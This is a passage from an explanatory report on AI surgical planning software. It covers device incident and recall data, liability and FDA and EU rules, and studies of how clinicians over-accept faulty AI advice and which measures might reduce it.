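FDA recorded the cause as "Device Design" and did not specify which step failed. Stryker learned of the problem through complaints, about 18 months after the guides went on sale. By then, 7,868 units were in circulation in the United States.

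### Why incident reports give no rates

Dividing the 41 reported ShapeMatch malfunctions by the 7,868 units (about one in 200) does not give the share of guides that were faulty, because the 41 include only malfunctions that someone noticed and reported, and the units are not a count of operations. FDA warns that the reports it receives often lack detail, sometimes describe the same incident, and cannot establish blame on their own.

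Faulty plans are especially unlikely to appear in such reports. If a surgeon corrects a plan on screen, there is no injury and usually nothing to report. If the surgeon approves a plan with the cup at the wrong angle and the hip dislocates months later, everyone may treat the dislocation as an ordinary complication.

Differences in reporting can also make two products look equally safe when they are not. Suppose surgeons use planning programs A and B for 10,000 operations each, and each program produces 200 faulty plans. Surgeons catch 180 of A's faulty plans and 100 of B's, and carry out the rest. If staff report one in 10 of the 20 carried out from A and one in 50 of the 100 from B, the database would contain two reports for each program. It would not show that surgeons carried out five times as many faulty plans from B as from A, or that they caught another 280.

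Searching a larger set of reports does not solve this. Reuters found at least 1,401 FDA reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI products, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Those 115 may include faults in ordinary code, and the other reports may include AI errors that nobody recognised. The list covers many kinds of device, including heart monitors and ultrasound software, so the totals are not specific to surgical planning.

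Recalls are better evidence that a defect existed, though not of how often it mattered. Reuters cites a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Weak testing before sale could explain early recalls, but so could closer monitoring of new software.

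Many recall records are also too brief to be useful. AAOS's *Device Recall Dashboard* lists a May 2022 recall of VELYS, a robotic system for joint replacement, and gives the reason only as "Software design". A surgeon reading that entry cannot tell whether the screen showed wrong values, the robot moved incorrectly or the program froze.

Incident reports contain even less about what the surgeon believed or would have planned alone, so they can seldom reveal automation bias. For example, there were at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic concluded that only one was a real miss, and told FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. That phrase could refer to carelessness or a badly designed screen.

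The surgeon's account may not settle the matter. A surgeon facing a lawsuit has reason to say both that the software misled them and that they checked it carefully. In the TruDi case, the surgeon was also a consultant to Acclarent, which paid the surgeon more than $550,000 in consulting fees from 2014 to 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi.

Better records would help investigators after an adverse event. *Auditable medical AI in surgery* (2026) argues that they will need to know on what basis a system gave its output, from which source, and when. A planning program could automatically save this information with the approved plan. With such a record, investigators could have immediately compared a ShapeMatch guide with the approved plan, though they still would not have known what the surgeon was thinking.

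### Who answers for an approved plan

In the United States, a patient can sue both the surgeon and the maker, and both can be liable for the same injury. A claim against the surgeon is usually for negligence, meaning that a reasonably careful surgeon would not have approved or carried out the plan. A claim against the maker can be based on a defective design, a product that departs from its specification, or inadequate warnings.

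How these rules apply depends on the fault. If a hip plan calls for an obviously oversized cup and the surgeon implants it, the surgeon has little excuse. If a ShapeMatch guide differed from the approved plan, the surgeon's signature is a weak defence for the maker, because the surgeon approved something else. A misplaced landmark is a harder case. The maker can argue that the surgeon had the chance to correct it, and the surgeon can argue that the program made the error hard to see.

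FDA clearance usually does not protect the maker from such a claim. Makers bring most planning software to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing product. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that clearance by this route does not block patients' claims under state law. The TruDi cases also involve a dispute over who counts as the maker, since Acclarent says it neither designed nor manufactured the system.

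The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) also has a white paper on AI liability, for which Hashimoto (2025) is the corresponding author. Its authors come from both surgery and law, and Hashimoto discloses consulting for Medtronic and a share in a patent on AI analysis of surgical video. A white paper can influence what courts regard as good practice, but it does not bind them. *Surgeons' Perspectives on Liability for the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Duffourc, Møllebæk and colleagues, 2025) used focus groups to study the views of surgeons in the United States and the European Union.

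### What regulators require

FDA addresses automation bias by name in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its final guidance on software that advises clinicians. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency warns that the bias can cause errors of commission and omission, and that it increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information.

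The guidance uses this idea to help decide which software FDA regulates as a medical device. A program can fall outside device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from the body.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a clinician's decision without directing it.
- It lets the clinician review the basis for its recommendation independently.

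For the last condition, FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language how the program works, which patients' data it relies on and how well it performed in testing. FDA also recommends that the program alert the clinician to missing or corrupted data. A surgeon would need much the same information to judge when a hip planner is likely to fail.

But a hip planner that works from a CT scan does not meet the first condition, so it is a device however well its output is explained. This guidance does not set out what the planner's maker must do about automation bias. FDA cleared AIJOINT and Formus Hip without any measure of how often surgeons catch a bad plan.

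Risk calculators can avoid device regulation more easily than software that analyses scans. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates the risk of death and complications after a lung transplant from the patient's characteristics and published evidence, as long as it meets the other conditions. If the same software also analysed scans, FDA would regulate it. So a surgeon may use a calculator that FDA has never reviewed to decide whether to operate, and rely on the maker's explanation to judge the calculator.

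According to the National Law Review, FDA's January 2026 revision removed most of the wording that automatically treated software for time-critical decisions as a device. FDA now also considers the urgency of the decision and the degree of automation when it assesses whether a clinician can review the advice independently.

Newer FDA advice on knee and hip guides deals more directly with the surgeon's approval. *Patient-Matched Guides for Orthopedic Implants* (2026), which the agency finalised in May, calls for "knowledgeable concurrence". The plan sent to the surgeon should give them enough information, in clear enough images, to understand what they are agreeing to. The maker should document the final approval and any changes the surgeon requests.

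Several of the recommendations would address failures like those of ShapeMatch. FDA advises makers to ensure that the approved plan stays intact through design and manufacture, and to set upper and lower limits for each planning value. It also advises them to describe how the surgeon would detect and correct a misaligned guide, and at which steps the surgeon could switch to standard instruments. The surgeon needs this separate check in theatre because the guide can be wrong even when the plan is sound. The recommendations are not binding, and makers can propose another approach.

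FDA has not yet settled how it will regulate language models that advise surgeons. In August 2026, the agency asked for comments on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). It plans to draft advice on these devices over the coming year and to finalise its broader guidance on AI devices, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

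The text of the European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may over-rely on its output, and disregard or override that output. The Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside certification, a category that includes much planning software.

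These duties do not apply to such devices yet. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027 for them, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as 2 August 2028. Even once the duties apply, Article 14 will not specify how many faulty plans a surgeon must be able to catch. A maker might try to comply by adding a warning about automation bias and an override button, but neither proves that surgeons will notice a misplaced landmark.

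The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give European patients a separate route to compensation sooner. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. A patient can claim without proving that the maker was negligent, but still has to show that the software was defective and caused the injury.

### Whether the surgeon's approval is a real safeguard

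Supporters of sign-off can point to surgeons who use it actively. In one study of knee plans, surgeons changed 91% of the defaults. Some ShapeMatch users found the error in theatre and completed the operation. The surgeon is also the only person who sees the plan and then the patient's bone. Personal responsibility gives the surgeon a reason to look carefully. If approval carried no responsibility, a maker's engineer could end up choosing the implant's position with no physician accountable for it.

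Critics can cite the experiment in which surgeons accepted 60.6% of wrong incision overlays. Makers may also rely on sign-off to make up for limited testing. Most AI devices can reach the US market without trials on patients. Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that FDA's traditional approach is "not up to the task" of ensuring their safety. The US health department replied that FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product. But current and former staff said that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA unit that assesses such software left in early 2025.

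It also seems unfair to hold surgeons responsible for a plan they lack the information to judge. In *“Care smarter” is the right goal* (Becker's Physician Leadership), a cardiothoracic surgeon objects to tools whose recommendations surgeons cannot question, because surgeons will still have to defend the decision. Fear of blame might make a surgeon in that position check the software's recommendations more carefully, or defer to them for self-protection.

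The two sides are partly describing different faults. Approval can catch an error only if the surgeon can see it at that point.

| Fault | Visible when the surgeon approves the plan? | Visible in theatre? |
|---|---|---|
| Cup too large for the socket | Often, on the CT slices | Usually, by feel |
| Misplaced pelvic landmark | Yes, if the program shows its markers on the bone | Seldom, if navigation uses the same landmark |
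| Guide that differs from the approved plan | No | Yes, with an independent check before cutting |
| Wrong instrument position on a navigation screen | No, because it arises during surgery | Only if the surgeon's own view contradicts it |

Sign-off is therefore a reasonable safeguard against the oversized cup, but it does not protect against the altered guide. How well it protects against the misplaced landmark depends on how the maker designs the screen and how long the surgeon spends checking it. If courts treated every signature as proof of a competent check, makers would have less reason to display the landmarks clearly. If makers were instead held responsible for faults their software hides, and surgeons for faults it shows plainly, both would have a reason to fix the problems they control.

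## Tests of ways to reduce over-acceptance

Requiring a surgeon's approval stops a faulty plan only if the surgeon looks for the fault, finds it, and trusts the evidence over the software. Researchers have tried to encourage this by having people commit to an answer before seeing the software's, hiding doubtful advice, adding explanations, and warning users about errors. Nearly all the participants were clinicians diagnosing or treating patients, or members of the public. No published test appears to have involved surgeons reviewing implant plans, so applying the results to surgical planning is extrapolation.

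### Deciding before seeing the advice

A surgeon who writes down an implant size before seeing the software's answer can compare the two, and will know if they are changing their own choice to match the software's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this idea on 150 members of the public in Spain, who read witness statements and judged how likely defendants were to be guilty. An AI assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. About half of the volunteers judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the rest saw the assessment first.

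On the third case, 66% of those who had not yet seen the AI's assessment judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. This difference measures the harm done by wrong advice, but not whether deciding first prevents it. The next step tested that, when the people who had decided first saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43% of them then chose the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At least 17 of the 49 people who had been right before seeing the assessment changed their minds. Only 10 people in the whole decide-first group adopted the AI's verdict, so at least seven of the 17 must have chosen the middle option, "medium", a compromise like that of a surgeon who moves a badly placed cup only halfway back.

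Recent practice without the software gives no better protection. In the third experiment of *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), 197 volunteers classified images of dark and light cells as healthy or diseased. The AI was wrong about every image of one type. Half of the volunteers classified 40 images alone before the AI was turned on. On the type that the AI got wrong, their error rate rose from 7% alone to 37% with the AI. They had shown that they could do the task, but the AI's label appeared together with each image, so they never had to commit to an answer first.

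Results for clinicians are not much more encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study in Milan, led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and switched to it in 33.9% when they had already given their own. The first figure can include mammograms that the radiologists would have misjudged anyway, whereas the second is meant to count only correct ratings that they abandoned, so deciding first may have prevented no errors.

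In the closest study from a surgical specialty, ear specialists gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's and still abandoned correct diagnoses fairly easily when the AI disagreed. None of them saw the AI's answer first, so the study cannot show whether the order helped.

Clinicians who decide before seeing advice still seem to benefit when it is good. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of diagnosis in which clinicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both groups did better than clinicians using conventional resources.

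The first answer also lets researchers see what the software changed. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their readings after seeing the AI's output. When they changed a rating, they cited overlooked findings and greater trust in the AI about equally often. When only their confidence changed, they mainly cited trust in the AI, which the researchers interpret as possible passive reassurance. If planning software prompted surgeons to give a reason for each edit, a hospital could see which edits followed a fresh look at the scan.

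The main drawback of doing a full unaided reading first is the time it takes. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, double-reading a mammogram took 21 seconds without AI and 13 with it, a saving that a full unaided reading would eliminate. But some of that saving may have come from less careful reading, since readers also caught 7% fewer cancers with the AI, although they raised fewer false alarms.

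### Withholding doubtful advice

In selective prediction, software hides an answer that is likely to be wrong and leaves the decision to the user. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Each clinician judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient suddenly struggles to breathe. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and each is treated differently.

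The clinicians handled three cases without AI. In the other six, an AI scored the likelihood of each cause. One group saw all the scores, including wrong ones. For the other group, the software hid the wrong scores and showed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the decisions where the AI's prediction was unreliable.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
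|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the scores recovered 5 of the 12 percentage points of accuracy lost to wrong advice. It eliminated the extra overtreatment, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments when the software showed no score as when it showed a wrong one. In acute respiratory failure, undertreatment may be the more dangerous error.

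They did this even though they had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians still took a missing score to mean that the condition was absent. That would be a natural mistake, because most software marks the problems it finds, and users get used to assuming that anything unmarked is fine. The researchers also suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily and seemed more likely causes. Another possible reason is that withholding treatment requires no action, so an unsure clinician who gets no prompt may leave it out.

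The mammogram readers in Nottingham made a similar error when the AI failed to mark a cancer. Jabbour's software, unlike theirs, displayed a clear message when it gave no output, so such a message may not be enough to stop people from feeling reassured.

Real software would probably do worse than this, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to hide every wrong score, along with a few correct ones. A commercial program would have to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, so it would show some wrong scores with high confidence and hide more correct ones.

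Selective prediction may suit implant planning better than diagnosis, because a surgeon can't leave a component's size blank. If the software withheld a landmark, the surgeon would have to place it before continuing with the plan. But a missing warning about weak bone could reassure a surgeon, just as a missing score reassured the clinicians.

### Explanations

An explanation might help a clinician reject bad advice by exposing the faulty reasoning behind it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) examined whether clinicians use explanations this way by analysing where 19 of the physicians in the intensive-care simulation looked. Beside each recommended dose, the screen showed four explanations, including one that ranked the patient data by their influence on the recommendation.

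Unsafe doses drew extra attention to the AI's screen, almost all of it to the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew about 94 looks with unsafe doses and 75 with safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if a larger study confirmed the increase, it would not show that physicians used the explanations. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more. Surgeons' opinions of an explanation are therefore poor evidence that it helps them catch errors.

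Heatmaps colour the parts of a mammogram that most influenced the AI. In the Milan study, radiologists with heatmaps followed the AI's wrong ratings about half as often as they had in earlier sessions, in 17.8% of cases when they saw the AI's rating first and 17.2% when they decided first. However, the heatmap session came last, after the same six radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice, so practice or growing suspicion of the AI could explain part of the drop. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 also implies a smaller improvement, from 36% to about 24%.

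The way the researchers created the errors may also have helped. They altered the AI's rating, but the heatmap probably still reflected the model's original analysis, so a radiologist could have noticed that the two did not match. When real software misreads an image, the heatmap comes from the same misreading and may support the wrong answer.

Other studies are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* cites an earlier randomised study by Jabbour's team, in which biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites several experiments in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance or even increased it. It also cites a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

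These results make more sense if an explanation's usefulness depends on whether it gives people something they can check. A statement that the software chose a size 5 component "for optimal coverage" only makes the choice sound better. A CT slice with the implant's outline drawn on it lets the surgeon see whether the metal overhangs the bone. The slice adds perhaps half a minute per component, and no one has tested whether it helps surgeons reject faulty plans.

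### Warnings and training

A warning takes only a few seconds to read. In the first experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, volunteers told that the AI was "20% wrong" followed its bad advice less often than those told nothing. The difference between that wording and "80% correct" could have been due to chance, so the evidence for giving an error rate is stronger than the evidence for preferring either wording. A general warning about errors and bias also helped in the second experiment. But in the third, volunteers who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than people working alone.

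The people who received no warning followed the AI even though they guessed that it was wrong 22% of the time, more than the true figure of 17%. They also followed its bad advice more often as the task went on, while those who had read "20% wrong" stayed about as cautious as they had been at the start. The warning seems to have worked more by keeping people on guard than by informing them. It did not make them worse at classifying the images on which the AI was right. The task lasted only 60 images, though, and a surgeon who sees the same warning on every plan for a year may stop reading it.

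Training takes more time and has weaker evidence behind it. In the Pakistan trial, all the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received flawed recommendations still did worse than those who received sound ones. The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but it did not test whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Familiarity with decision-support software might help people interpret the absence of a score. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, hiding wrong scores fully restored the accuracy of clinicians who had used such software before. Clinicians without that experience regained only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with software may not explain the difference.

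A more direct kind of training lets people watch the software fail. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites experiments in which users who saw an AI make mistakes early on followed it less, though they may then have trusted it too little. Surgeons could spend an hour on a dozen real plans, some of them faulty, from the program they are about to use. The sound plans would matter as much as the faulty ones, because the surgeons would also need to learn when to accept a plan.

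### One knee plan, step by step

A hospital could combine several of these measures in one planning session. Suppose a surgeon is planning a total knee replacement with a custom cutting guide. Before the default plan appears, the surgeon studies the scan and records a femoral size of 5, a tibial size of 4 and a tibial cut square to the shin bone. The software then shows its plan and highlights the one setting that differs, a femoral size of 6. The surgeon checks the femoral component on the CT slices, chooses a size and notes the reason.

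The surgeon should record only a few settings. Recording three might take two minutes, whereas drafting a complete 3D plan by hand first would cancel the time the software saves.

The comparison would also produce many false alarms. The manufacturer's femoral size matched the size the surgeon approved in only 68% of the knee plans that Lambrechts and colleagues analysed. If surgeons disagreed with the default that often, 100 plans would produce 32 highlighted femoral sizes, which would take about an hour to review at two minutes each. Many would be close calls, since surgeons in the study by Schoenmakers and colleagues often chose a different size when they reviewed the same knee again. Highlighting only differences of two sizes or more would save time but miss smaller errors.

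Some faults would not show up in the comparison. If the software marks the centre of the ankle 1 cm too far to one side on a shin bone 36 cm long, the reference line tilts by about 1.6 degrees. When the surgeon asks for a cut at 0 degrees, the plan will still show 0 degrees, because the software measures the angle from the wrong line. Checking the leg's current alignment against a standing X-ray might not reveal the error either, since Pflüger and colleagues found that standing X-rays and lying scans differed by more than 1.6 degrees on average.

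Software that flags uncertain landmarks could prevent a misplaced ankle marker. It would leave the marker unplaced, and the surgeon would place it on the scan. This works only if the software's uncertainty predicts its errors well, because a marker misplaced with high confidence would not be flagged. Asking the surgeon to confirm one randomly chosen unflagged landmark in each plan might catch some of those errors.

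The software could also occasionally plant an error, such as a tibial component two sizes too large, and record whether the surgeon corrects it. The table compares the steps, and its times are rough estimates.

| Step | Nearest evidence | Tested in surgeons? | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record sizes and alignment first | No clear protection among the public or six radiologists | Ear specialists decided first, but without a comparison group | 2 minutes a plan |
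| Highlight differences | Intensive-care physicians noticed doses far from their own | No | 2 minutes a difference |
| Mark uncertain landmarks | Withholding wrong scores helped clinicians but left undertreatment high | No, though partial organ highlights helped surgeons watching videos | 1 minute a landmark |
| Plant occasional errors | Researchers slipped known cancers into radiologists' normal work | Only in a one-off experiment with incision lines | 3 minutes a planted error |

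### Measuring detection with planted errors

Airport security software routinely inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener immediately afterwards. A planning program could similarly plant an error in a surgical plan, then reveal it and restore the original plan when the surgeon presses "approve". The program would have to make it impossible for an altered plan to reach the factory. The ShapeMatch recall showed that a guide can differ from the approved plan by accident. Testing surgeons on old cases in a separate session would be safer, but they would know it was a test.

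Suppose a department reviews 600 plans a year and plants errors in 30 of them. If the surgeons correct 21, they detect 70% of planted errors, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 83%. This estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem in the department, but not to rank individual surgeons, because each would see only a few planted errors.

The detection rate for planted faults would also help estimate how many real faults surgeons miss. If surgeons corrected 14 real faults in the same year and detected real faults at the same rate as planted ones, about 70%, then there were about 20 real faults and surgeons missed 6. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate, they could have missed anywhere from 3 to 13. The estimate would be too low if the planted faults were easier to spot than real ones. The department should also count unnecessary changes, since surgeons who expect tests may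 start editing sound plans.

Planted errors could improve detection as well as measure it, because people tend to miss more faults when faults are rare. But a surgeon who sees something odd might assume it is a test and fail to report a real defect. Hospitals would therefore still need to check the software itself. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) recommends regular local audits of AI systems in radiology, especially after updates. In an accompanying editorial, Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook a change if they are used to good performance.

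### Whether surgeons keep the skill to judge a plan

Deciding first helps only if the surgeon can still make a good plan alone. The best-known evidence that clinicians may lose such skills comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the live picture. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,443 examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

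Critics point out that this was an observational study, so the patients or working conditions may have differed between the two periods. The centres did many more colonoscopies after introducing AI, including those done with it, so the endoscopists may have been more tired. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have developed a habit of waiting for the software to mark something, and could perhaps unlearn it quickly.

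Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, argue that fears of deskilling are premature in orthopaedics. They think it becomes a concern only once software does a task by itself, and compare AI to the calculator, which freed mathematicians for harder problems. But the colonoscopy software only assisted the endoscopists, so if the Polish result holds up, skills can decline without full automation. Oettl and colleagues also cite radiology residents who made fewer scoring errors with AI, but this doesn't show what the residents could do without it.

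They worry more about "never-skilling", in which trainees start using AI so early that they never learn the basics. In hip planning, the risk is probably greatest for difficult cases. Surgeons and residents template ordinary joints about equally well, which suggests that people learn to do it quickly. But the senior surgeon did much better than the resident on the severely dysplastic hips studied by Danacı and colleagues. A trainee who only ever edits default plans might never close that gap, and software is also more likely to fail on unusual anatomy.

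People can also learn the software's mistakes. After the biased AI was switched off in Vicente and Matute's second experiment, volunteers who had worked with it still misclassified 18% of the images it used to get wrong, while volunteers who had never used it misclassified 5%. In the third experiment, those who had worked with the AI misclassified 33%. The volunteers were learning a new task, and experienced surgeons may be less easily influenced. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also cites a case study in which clinicians' own decisions shifted after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. If a planner routinely chose cups one size too large, surgeons might come to see that size as normal. Their own plans would then agree with the software's, so planning first would no longer expose the error.

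Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, consider the erosion of manual skill by AI a plausible hazard that has not been established. They recommend measuring what surgeons can do without AI and running simulations in which the software gives wrong prompts or navigation fails.

The same approach would work for implant planning. Once a year, each surgeon could plan ten old cases alone, including some difficult ones, and then review ten default plans, some with known faults. The two tests would measure different skills, since a surgeon might become slow at drafting plans but still be good at spotting bad ones. Ten 2D templates would probably take less than an hour. Ten manual 3D plans would take more than five hours at the 32 minutes each that Huo and colleagues recorded. To find out whether default plans cause a loss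 of skill, researchers could randomly assign trainees to record their own plan first or to start from the default, and give both groups the same tests after a year.
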